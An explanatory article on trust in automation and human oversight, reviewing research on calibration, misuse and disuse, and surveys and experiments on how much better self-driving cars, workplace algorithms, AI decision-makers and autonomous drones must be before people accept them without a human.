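# Trust in AI Systems and the Preference for Human Oversight

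## What do trust, reliance and human oversight mean?

Research on trust in automation studies how people decide whether to depend on a machine that sometimes fails, and what happens when they depend on it too much or too little. The field took shape in the 1980s, when personal computers brought complex automation to far more people, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021). Related research examines whether people want a machine to decide at all. Many say they want a human to supervise an automated system, or to do the job instead, unless the machine is far better than a person. But in several studies, people readily choose the machine when it performs better or costs less.

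A car that keeps its lane and distance by itself on a motorway illustrates most of the concepts. The driver has to watch the road and take over if the car makes a mistake. Trust is the driver's expectation that the car will steer safely. Reliance is what the driver does, such as leaving the system on or looking down at a phone. Reliability is how often the car steers correctly. An override happens when the driver takes the wheel and steers differently. Human oversight is the arrangement in which someone watches or checks a machine and can change what it does.

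### Trust and reliance

The standard definition comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and between people and machines. The review defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. For example, a driver needs to trust a car only when they can't be certain what it will do and have something to lose if it makes a mistake.

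Lee and See chose the word "attitude" because earlier authors had defined trust as a belief, an intention or a behaviour. They drew on the work of the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence and reliance is the behaviour, so factors other than trust can also affect whether someone relies on a system. For example, a driver who trusts the system may still steer by hand on a two-minute trip because switching it on isn't worth the trouble, while a tired driver may leave it on without trusting it much.

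Self-confidence also affects reliance. In the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, operators tended to use manual control when they trusted themselves more than the machine. In one study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and use more among people driving in a familiar city than among those driving in an unfamiliar one.

Reliance also affects trust. If a driver never switches the system on, their distrust can't fade because they never see it succeed. A driver who relies on it heavily sees it succeed often, checks it less, and may overlook the occasional fault. In Lee and See's model, people base their trust on what the automation has done so far (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). A new owner has no record of the car's performance and may trust it only because the manual describes it as made for motorways.

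### When trust is appropriate

Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. These are easier to understand with numbers, if the driver's expected success rate stands in for trust.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches a system's capability. Suppose a self-driving car takes 90 of every 100 sharp bends correctly. A driver who expects 90 is well calibrated, one who expects 99 overtrusts the car, and one who expects 70 distrusts it.

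Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes better machines from worse ones. Suppose three cars can handle 60, 80 and 98 bends out of 100. A driver who expects them to handle 84, 86 and 88 has poor resolution, because the expectations span only 4 bends while the cars' actual abilities span 38. A driver who expects 50, 70 and 88 has good resolution but is badly calibrated, because each expectation is ten bends too low.

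Specificity is whether a person trusts the right part of the system at the right time. If a car steers correctly in 99 cases out of 100 but brakes for stationary vehicles in only 71, a driver who expects 85 from the car as a whole trusts the steering too little and the brakes too much. Reliability can also vary over time. If the steering succeeds 99 times in 100 on dry days and 79 times on wet ones, and it rains one day in five, the average is 95. A driver who expects 95 every day is right on average over the year but overestimates the steering by 16 points whenever it rains.

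*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, and attributes part of the confusion to researchers who mix it up with appropriate reliance. The review describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke that shows why the difference matters. Information about an expert system improved people's sense of how reliable it was but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

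### Misuse, disuse and false alarms

The terms "misuse" and "disuse", which describe inappropriate reliance on automation, come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). The paper also defines "use", a neutral term for a person's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not. In Lee and See's example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Misuse includes complacency (checking a system less than its failure rate warrants) and automation bias (following a recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong). Disuse is failing to rely on automation when one should, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

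The last term, abuse, is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects the people who work with it. For example, a carmaker might automate steering because it can, and leave the driver whatever tasks remain. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so an operator's mistake may result from a designer's or manager's earlier decision.

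They blame much disuse on false alarms, which even a good system can easily produce. A warning system can fail by missing a hazard or by sounding when there is none (a false alarm). Suppose a collision warning monitors 10,000 stretches of road, 10 of which hold a real hazard. It sounds at 9 of the 10, but also on 1 percent of the harmless stretches, or about 100 false alarms. The system is right on 99 percent of stretches, yet only one alarm in twelve points to a real hazard, so a driver may reasonably start ignoring the alarms. A system that never sounded would be useless, even though it would be right on 99.9 percent of stretches.

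A less sensitive setting would produce fewer false alarms but more misses. Parasuraman and Riley complain that designers often choose the setting without considering the base rate, which is how often the hazard occurs.

### In the loop, on the loop and full automation

Human oversight comes in degrees. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. For example, a car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it. With a human on the loop, the car changes lanes by itself while the driver watches and can step in. Under full automation, no person approves or watches individual decisions, as in a driverless taxi that no one monitors remotely.

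*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of people who oversee AI systems, uses Baum and Laux's distinction between a human in the loop, who is necessary for the process to produce any output, and a human on the loop, who stands outside the process and can correct it. If the person does nothing, the process stops in the first case and continues in the second. For example, a car that needs its driver's approval to change lanes will stay in its lane if the driver is inattentive, while a car that the driver can only override will change lanes anyway. Baum and Laux count only the on-the-loop role as oversight in the strict sense, because a person in the loop is part of the process.

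Other papers use the terms more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) counts both roles as oversight and traces "human in the loop" to three separate traditions. The human's job was to prevent harm in aviation, to authorise an action in autonomous weapons, and to supply training data in machine learning. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a survey study, applies the phrase wherever the human keeps the main authority to decide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews results in aggregate. This is full automation with an audit afterwards, since nobody looks at individual decisions as they happen. A survey respondent who asks for "a human in the loop" could have any of these meanings in mind.

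### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Researchers most often measure trust by asking people about it. Kohn and colleagues found that the most commonly used published questionnaire is a 12-item checklist that Jian and colleagues introduced in 2000. People rate statements such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable", typically from 1 to 7. Even more often, researchers make up a scale for their own study, often a single question about how much the participant trusts the system. Such questions are quick to ask and easy to repeat, but results from different home-made scales are hard to compare. The established checklist also has problems, including a bias towards positive answers.

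Surveys of the public usually measure preferences instead. Researchers describe a machine and a person, then ask respondents which should do the job, or how much better the machine would have to be before they would accept it. The smallest improvement a respondent would accept is their switching point. Surveys can cover machines that nobody has yet built or simulated. However, respondents give nothing up by choosing a human, who in real life may be slower or more expensive.

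Experiments can supply some of the missing vulnerability by putting money at stake. In the trust game that Berg and colleagues devised in 1995, a participant receives a sum and learns that whatever they send to a partner may be tripled. Researchers use the amount sent as a measure of trust, and have since run the game with machines as the partner. Experimenters can also pay people for accuracy and let them choose between a human's judgment and an algorithm's. Algorithm aversion, the preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better, can then cost them money. A stake is still an imperfect measure of trust, because some people will gamble on a partner they do not trust.

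Finally, researchers can measure behaviour, such as how long people leave the automation on, whether they hand it a task, how fast they accept its advice, and how often they check it or take over. Some authors use "reliance" only for leaving a machine alone and "compliance" for acting on its advice or alarms; the broader sense of reliance covers both. Behaviour also needs interpretation, because a person who agrees with a system 90 times in 100 may have deferred to it or may have reached the same answers independently. Most experiments therefore record the person's own answer before showing the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 did this.

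Those studies use a demanding standard, under which appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. If a system is right 90 times in 100 and a person alone is right 70 times, a person who always follows the system gets 20 more answers right but is still counted as over-relying ten times. Lee and See are more lenient, arguing that relying on imperfect automation can be the sensible policy even though some outcomes will be wrong. Their view is more reasonable when the person cannot tell which ten answers are wrong.

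How much people say they trust automation often doesn't match how much they use it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. As automation became more reliable, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as use. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once with automation that was 70 or 90 percent reliable. The kind of task and the workload predicted how much the aviators used the automation, but their general readiness to trust technology and their trust in this system did not. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, and some experiments find a strong one. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*,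 trust ratings correlated with following an automated aid's advice at 0.59 in one group and 0.67 in another, though even the higher correlation leaves more than half of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

Interviews suggest one reason for the gap between trust and reliance. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said AI systems were bad at mathematics but used them anyway, because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Distrust reported in a survey is therefore weak evidence that people will refuse to use a system, just as heavy use is weak evidence that they trust it.

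### What "nearly perfect" can mean

People who want a human in charge often say they would accept a machine if it were nearly perfect. "Nearly perfect" can refer to the share of cases the machine gets right, the share of human errors it removes, or its rank among human performers. A machine can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

Suppose human drivers merge onto a motorway without error 999 times in 1,000. A self-driving car with the same 99.9 percent success rate would make just as many errors. If the car instead succeeded 9,999 times in 10,000, its success rate would be less than a tenth of a percentage point higher, but it would make 90 percent fewer errors than people do. The share of errors removed is one minus the ratio of the machine's error rate to the human error rate, so it depends heavily on how good people already are.

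Suppose people are right 60 percent of the time on a hard forecasting task and a machine is right 64 percent of the time. The machine is still wrong in more than a third of cases and makes only 10 percent fewer errors than people do. But if human forecasters all score within a few points of one another, it may beat 99 out of 100 of them. It would then meet the standard of being "better than nearly every expert" but not that of being "right nearly every time". If the best possible forecast is right only 65 percent of the time, no machine could meet the second standard.

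## How good must a machine be before people will do without a human?

The answer depends on the job, on what the machine offers besides accuracy, and on how researchers word the question. In surveys about self-driving cars, most people want the car to be much safer than the average driver. In surveys about office jobs and everyday decisions, many accept a machine once it is better or cheaper than a person. Some people refuse a machine in certain roles however well it performs, but few studies can show how many.

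### Self-driving cars

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would need to be before they would ride in it. The researchers ran three studies with a total of 4,566 people, and registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data. To compare the standards people set for machines and humans, they had about half of the participants in each study answer for a self-driving car and the rest for a human ride-sharing driver.

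In the first study, a nationally representative sample of 1,745 people used a slider from 0 to 100 to complete a statement that they would ride in a car that "at minimum, drove X% more safely than the average human". The instructions said that a car 10 percent safer would avoid 10 percent of the accidents that average drivers have, and a car 100 percent safer would avoid them all. Only 11 percent of respondents would ride in a car 10 percent safer.

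Participants also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 percent. Many drivers can have fewer accidents than average, because a few bad drivers raise the average, but it is hard to believe that the typical driver has two-thirds fewer. Among people asked about self-driving cars, those who thought they were at least 10 percent safer than the average driver had about a tenth of the others' odds of accepting a car that was 10 percent safer than average. Refusing would make sense if they were right about themselves, since the car would be no safer than they are.

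Shariff and colleagues suspected that many people had read the percentages as ranks, so they used ranks in the second study, with 896 people. The car now had to be "a safer driver than X% of drivers in the US". The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers, which shows the inflation more clearly, because only half of drivers can be safer than the median. Respondents again demanded more of the car than of a human driver, except at the lowest levels of safety. This study's wording was also flawed. The instructions described safety as a lower lifetime chance of dying in a crash, but respondents had to give a rank on the slider, and the top of the slider was labeled "Only if it were 100% safe", which is not a rank.

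The third study recruited 1,925 people in May 2018 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. On average, they wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68 percent. The researchers also tested whether people demand so much of self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving. They told half of the participants that most people wrongly consider themselves better than average, and gave driving as an example. These participants placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, while the other half placed themselves at the 73rd. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change detectably. So people who think highly of their own driving tend to demand more of self-driving cars, but their high opinion of themselves isn't clearly the cause. Cautious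 people, for instance, may both drive carefully and want safer machines.

A rank of 79 is far from perfect, since about a fifth of today's drivers would still be at least as safe as the car. Suppose 100 drivers have a total of 100 crashes in a decade. The 20 worst drivers average 2.1 crashes each, 60 ordinary drivers average 0.8, and the 20 best average 0.5. A car with 0.6 crashes would be safer than 80 of the 100 drivers but would prevent only 40 percent of the average driver's crashes. A car 10 percent safer than average would have 0.9 crashes and be safer than only the 20 worst drivers. One person could therefore reject the car that is "10 percent safer" and accept the one that still crashes 60 percent as often as the average driver. Their demand would look extreme if measured by the car's rank among drivers, but moderate if measured by the reduction in crashes.

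Some people were also more willing to ride in a self-driving car than the averages suggest. In the second study, 19 people would have ridden in one that ranked at the bottom for safety, while only one person would have accepted a human driver that bad. All of these answers were about hypothetical rides, and few respondents could have tried a driverless car at the time.

### The cost of waiting

Setting a high safety standard for self-driving cars can lead to more deaths if people keep driving themselves while they wait for better machines. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled this effect for the United States. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and improve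 until they are about 90 percent safer in 2035. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early cars save 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000, so waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, or some 10,000 a year over the 50 years.

Very little of the difference in lives saved comes from the initial 10 percent improvement in safety. Making every car 10 percent safer would have saved about 3,700 of the more than 37,000 people who died on American roads in 2016. Most of the gain comes from starting earlier, because drivers take decades to replace their cars and the model assumes that self-driving cars improve faster when more of them are on real roads. If manufacturers could improve them just as fast with simulations and small test fleets, starting early would save fewer additional lives. Early introduction saved more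 lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran, but every scenario came from the same model.

Shariff and colleagues see public reluctance as an obstacle to introducing self-driving cars early, because people would not use a car that is only 10 percent safer. Their 11 percent figure is less of a problem for the RAND scenario than it seems, because most buyers in that scenario are sceptical at first and the cars take 40 years to reach 80 percent of the miles driven, so a small group of early adopters is enough to begin with. A greater danger is that a crash by a fairly safe car could turn the public against all self-driving cars. Kalra acknowledged this and concluded that the right time is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company and stated that this had no influence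 on the research.

### When a better machine persuades people

In many other jobs, people become much more willing to use a machine once they hear that it does the work better. In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) surveyed Americans about 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, each of 2,357 adults rated a sample of the occupations twice, first with the AI of the time and then with an imagined AI that outperformed humans at a lower cost. The share of occupations that the public would hand over to AI rose from 30 to 58 percent.

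These percentages count occupations, so they do not mean that 58 percent of Americans accept automation. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings on average, which makes the overall pattern more reliable than the result for any one job. The imagined AI was both better and cheaper, so the survey cannot show how many people would accept a machine that was better but cost the same.

Friis and Riley found that 12 percent of occupations stayed off-limits even then. Another 30 percent or so were not off-limits, but the public still would not automate them. Friis and Riley also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how morally repugnant it would be to use AI in each job. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and marriage and family therapists 5.64, while file clerks scored 2.17. Athletes scored 5.52, perhaps for a different reason, since a machine that runs faster than a sprinter has not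 really done the sprinter's job.

Many people who oppose replacing a worker with AI may still accept its use in the job. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from the Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that 94 to 96 percent of survey respondents endorsed AI as a tool that supports human workers.

Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, asked about single decisions instead of whole occupations. They gave 3,971 people on Mechanical Turk one of four imaginary situations: applying for a bank loan, seeking a place in a clinical trial, contesting a traffic fine, or hoping to win a coffee-shop gift card. They randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm to decide the case, described the cost, speed and error rate of both, and then let the person switch. In some versions of the traffic case, the fine was $250 whoever decided, while in others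 it was $200 with the algorithm and $300 with the human judge.

In a summary for Brookings, *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, Bambauer and Risch report that 52.2 percent of participants chose the algorithm. The share varied with what they knew about it:

| Situation | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Algorithm costs the same as the human | 43% |
| Algorithm is cheaper or offers a larger benefit | 61% |
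| Algorithm is as fast as the human | 48% |
| Algorithm is faster | 57% |
| No information on either one's accuracy | 35% |
| Gift card | 56.4% |
| Bank loan | 58.4% |
| Traffic fine | 44% |

The overall figure of 52.2 percent overstates people's preference for algorithms, because the survey sometimes made the algorithm cheaper or faster than the human but never more expensive or slower. When cost and speed were both equal, only 38 percent chose the algorithm. The survey is better evidence that people respond to practical advantages than that they prefer algorithms in general.

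Accuracy mattered a great deal. When one decision-maker had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74 percent of people chose the more accurate one. When the two were equally accurate, people split about evenly. With no information about accuracy, 65 percent chose the human, probably because many assumed that the algorithm made more mistakes. But some people would also trade accuracy for money. Only 26 percent chose an error-prone algorithm over a human of unknown accuracy at the same price, but 42 percent did when the algorithm offered a better deal.

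Information about an algorithm can make people more willing to choose it, even if the information doesn't directly concern error rates. *Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023) found that people split about evenly between a human and an algorithm when they knew nothing about either. After a very brief account of the data the algorithm used, there was a large shift towards the algorithm. *In Praise of Computation* (2025), also by Sunstein and Reisch, adds that a significant number of people did not change their minds.

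Bambauer and Risch conclude that people want a human more often as the stakes rise. The comparison between the gift card and the traffic fine supports this, but the bank loan does not fit well, because people chose the algorithm about as often for the loan as for the gift card, which matters far less. The traffic case also differs from the others in more than its stakes. The driver is accused of an offense, admits to a "rolling stop" that most drivers would also make, and may hope that a human judge will be lenient. Participants earned fifty cents for completing the survey and had nothing to gain or lose from their choice.

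### Weapons

Weapons are a harder test, because a machine's mistake can kill civilians. Opinion polls suggest firm opposition to leaving lethal decisions to machines. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a poll of 1,976 American adults for the technology policy think tank ITIF, found that 79 percent agreed that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. It also found that 75 percent agreed that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. The poll doesn't show whether people object mainly on principle, as "always" suggests, or whether a better machine could change their minds, as "not yet" suggests.

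Experiments can test how good a machine must be by changing its error rate and keeping the rest of the scenario the same. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp with either a drone whose human pilot chose the target or an autonomous drone that chose its own. The researchers gave some participants no information about errors. They told others that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, or that the autonomous drone was slightly or much less likely to do so.

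With no information about errors, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. Telling people that the risks were equal doubled the odds of choosing it. A slight advantage in accuracy then multiplied the odds by about ten, but a large advantage did not raise them statistically significantly further. Together with the initial 7 percent, these ratios imply that roughly 13 percent chose the autonomous drone at equal risk, 60 percent when it was slightly more accurate and 65 percent when it was much more accurate.

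Much of the initial opposition seems to come from an assumption that the machine makes more mistakes. When the researchers asked another 300 Americans to guess the risk of hitting the wrong target, the average guess was 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. But this assumption is not the only reason, because people who thought the risks were about equal also tended to prefer the human pilot. Telling participants that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no detectable difference.

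These results are hard to reconcile with the poll if its answers are taken at face value. If both samples resemble the American public, roughly two people in five would agree that a human must always make the final decision and would also choose the autonomous drone once it was slightly more accurate. Some may see no contradiction, because a human commander still orders the attack in the experiment. Others may never have considered a more accurate machine until the researchers described one.

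Accuracy also affects support for autonomous weapons outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Mind over Metal*. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of error. Overall support was highest in China. Support did not differ significantly whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, which answers the concern that earlier experiments had inflated support by using terrorists as targets.

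### Standards at work and in private life

The same person may hold a machine to different standards at work and in private life. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, asked people how important it was that AI tools give accurate results in each setting. Of the 170 people who answered both questions, 24.1 percent called accuracy "extremely important" at work and 8.8 percent did so in private life. The shares who called it at least "very important" were 67.0 percent at work and 32.9 percent in private life.

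A mistake at work can harm a client or get someone fired, while a bad film recommendation only wastes an evening. The survey supports the idea that people treat these cases differently, but it does not measure how accurate a machine must be before they will do without a human. Someone who calls accuracy "extremely important" might accept 95 percent or insist on 99.9, and the questionnaire did not define "accurate." Its questions were also about tools that people use, not machines that decide alone.

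The sample is another weakness. The survey had 300 respondents in September 2024, and the paper reports a nonresponse rate of about 14 percent for each of the two questions. At least 215 people should then have answered both, so the figure of 170 is hard to explain. The gap between work and private life is large enough that it may well appear in a better survey, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

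### Measuring the switching point directly

Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment in which each person would consider a series of steadily better machines and have a clear way to refuse all of them. None of the studies above does both. They planned to recruit about 1,500 American adults and ask each of them about either autonomous weapons or AI judges. Half would consider an AI that acts without real-time human involvement, and the other half one with human oversight.

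Participants first choose between the existing human system and an AI with equal results. The researchers then offer an AI that is 1 percent better, followed by 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent. Anyone who refuses at 30 percent considers improvements of 40, 50, 75 and 100 percent, and can refuse these too. A participant who rejects the AI at 10 percent and accepts it at 20, for example, has a switching point of 20 percent.

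Each participant goes through this sequence separately for performance, equal treatment and cost. For weapons, performance means military success, and protection of civilians takes the place of equal treatment. A person might accept AI judges that treat racial groups more equally but refuse ones that only save money. Later questions measure how much of one benefit people would give up for another, such as how much public safety they would give up for more equal treatment.

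Comparing the two versions of the AI could show how much people value human oversight. If the typical switching point for AI judges were 30 percent without oversight and 5 percent with it, oversight would make up for a large gap in performance. But Chan and Kurtis define oversight as a human who "authorizes or can override each decision". This covers both a human in the loop and a human on the loop, so the experiment can't show which one people want.

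The switching points will also depend on how participants interpret a percentage improvement. Suppose human judges decide 80 percent of cases correctly. An AI that is 30 percent more accurate would have to be right 104 percent of the time, which is impossible. An AI that makes 30 percent fewer errors would be right 86 percent of the time. Someone who refuses a "30 percent improvement" may therefore think the gain is too small, or may not believe it is possible.

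Chan and Kurtis also try to give participants' answers real consequences. They promise to send the results to policymakers, and they set aside 100 dollars for a group that campaigns against AI in the relevant field, such as Stop Killer Robots. Participants can cancel, reduce, keep or increase the donation, but they lose some or all of a 75-cent bonus if they change it. The researchers carry out only one randomly selected participant's choice, so changing the donation costs about a twentieth of a cent on average. The effect on the campaign group is therefore a more serious incentive than the bonus. Chan and Kurtis scheduled the survey for the second half of May 2026 and had not published results by early December.

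### Who has a threshold, and who always refuses?

To distinguish people who would accept a machine once it performs well enough from those who would refuse even a perfect one, researchers need to offer an extremely good machine and let people answer "never". The sliders in the driving studies had no "never" option, so a person who would never ride in a self-driving car had to choose 100 or leave the question blank. In the first study, 255 of the 2,000 people left at least one key question unanswered, as did 104 of the 1,000 in the second. Some of them may have meant "never", so the share of people who would never ride is unknown.

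The weapons experiment gives a better estimate of how many people would always refuse the machine. When the autonomous drone was much more accurate, about 65 percent of Americans chose it and about 35 percent still chose the human pilot. The true share is probably smaller, because some of that 35 percent may have disbelieved the figures or wanted an even larger advantage. However, support was hardly higher when the drone's advantage was large than when it was slight, which suggests that few of the remaining opponents were waiting for better performance.

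The closest comparison for everyday decisions comes from Bambauer and Risch's survey, which first assigned some people to an error-prone human. When the algorithm had a low error rate, 72 percent of them switched to it and 28 percent stayed with the human. The 28 percent is a high estimate of outright refusal, because people in the survey tended to keep whichever decision-maker they started with.

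Friis and Riley's 12 percent is a share of occupations, so it cannot be compared with these figures. It shows, though, that refusal depends on the job as well as the person. Someone may reject an AI priest however well it performs, yet accept a machine for the parish's filing as soon as it is cheaper than a clerk.

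## Has the wish for human control faded as machines have improved?

People's stated wish for human control has hardly faded. Driverless taxis are the best test, because they already carry passengers and have a safety record that researchers can compare with human driving. They have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the same areas, yet about seven in ten Americans would be uncomfortable riding in one. People's behaviour has changed more. Frequent users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, give the agents more freedom than new users do, although they also interrupt them more often.

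### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 90% of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company compares its crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are approximate because they come from Waymo's rounded figures.

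| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

These reductions are far larger than the 10 percent improvement that most people rejected in Shariff and colleagues' first study.

To estimate the crash rate for human drivers, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and traffic estimates for the areas where its taxis operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. They work out how many vehicles crash per million miles, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, they raise the human rate because a federal study estimated that the police never hear of 32 percent of them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would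 be about 74 percent instead of 82. They make no such adjustment for serious crashes.

Three serious crashes are too few for a precise estimate. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. The total may also rise, because Waymo counts a serious crash only once it has obtained the police report. Three more crashes would lower the reduction to 90 percent. Waymo has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Even so, there is strong evidence that its cars are much safer than the average driver on the streets they use.

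Waymo did the analysis itself, but it relies on crash reports that regulators require, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The average driver is a fairly lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addressed this by comparing Waymo with people driving recent models. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims. The results may not hold on freeways or in snow. Waymo's cars can also request information from a remote worker in unusual situations, so the record is for cars with occasional human help.

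### Public opinion of driverless cars

Most Americans remain wary of driverless cars. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, described in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026), 71 percent said they would feel uncomfortable as passengers, including 43 percent who said they would be "not at all" comfortable. Only 7 percent said they would be extremely or very comfortable. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73 percent uneasy.

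Fear of self-driving cars has risen and fallen in surveys by AAA, the American motoring organisation, without declining steadily. The share of drivers who would be afraid to ride in one was 73 percent in 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). It was 55 percent in 2022 and 68 percent in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet, and 61 percent in early 2025, according to InsideEVs. In the 2025 survey, 13 percent said they would trust such a car, compared with 9 percent a year earlier and 15 percent in 2022, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*. With only 888 respondents, the rise from 9 to 13 percent may be little more than chance.

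In a separate annual survey, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) reports that drivers increasingly preferred systems such as Level 2, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. Drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars, but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) describes a poll in which residents accepted tests of Waymo's cars only with a human driver behind the wheel.

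Still, some people may ride in self-driving cars even if they feel uncomfortable. In a July 2025 Marist Poll, 45 percent of Americans said they were likely or very likely to try a self-driving taxi, about twice the share who were at least somewhat comfortable in Pew's later survey. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it. Trust also depends on what or whom the car carries. In a survey by the market research firm JD Power, reported by Auto Dealer Today, 54 percent would trust a self-driving car to pick up food and 31 percent would trust one with their children.

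### Does riding in one change people's minds?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea of riding in one. In Pew's survey, 40 percent of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 percent of people who had never ridden in one. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, found a similar gap in the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey, which 8,567 adults answered in February and March 2026. In that survey, 72 percent of past riders felt comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of the others. These percentages are higher than Pew's because they include people who were only "somewhat comfortable".

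The gap between riders and non-riders does not prove that riding made people comfortable, because those who already liked the idea were more likely to try it. Out of every 1,000 people in the Heartbeat survey, about 70 had ridden, and 50 of those were comfortable. Of the 930 who had not ridden, about 195 were comfortable. If riding changed nobody's mind, then 50 of the 245 people who were already comfortable chose to ride, compared with 20 of the 755 who were not. Comfortable people would then be about eight times as likely to try a ride, which is plausible because taking the taxi is voluntary.

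Younger and more educated people were more likely to have ridden, and they were also more comfortable with the cars in general. In the Heartbeat survey, 18.1 percent of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3.1 percent of those with some college or an associate degree. The figures were 12.8 percent for people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1 percent for those aged 65 or older. Riding probably reassures some people, but these surveys cannot show how many. A better test would offer free rides to randomly chosen people and compare their views with those of people who received no offer.

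Even if riding caused the whole gap, too few people have ridden to change national opinion much. Among all Heartbeat respondents, 24.7 percent were comfortable riding alone, less than four percentage points above the share among those who had never ridden.

Riding seems to have much less effect on the wish for control. About three-quarters of respondents wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and past riders were just as likely to want this as everyone else. This is more striking because past riders chose to ride and are unusually favourable to the technology in other ways. But it is easy to agree that a car should have an emergency control, and the past riders had ridden anyway. Many of them may want manual control but be willing to do without it.

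### Do people know the safety record?

Some people may be uncomfortable with self-driving cars because they don't know how safe the cars are. In the experiments on weapons and everyday decisions, many people chose the machine once they heard that it made fewer mistakes. The Pew and Heartbeat results do not show what respondents knew about crash rates. In the Heartbeat survey, 81 percent knew that companies offered self-driving rides, but only about one in five trusted AI-powered transport to be more reliable.

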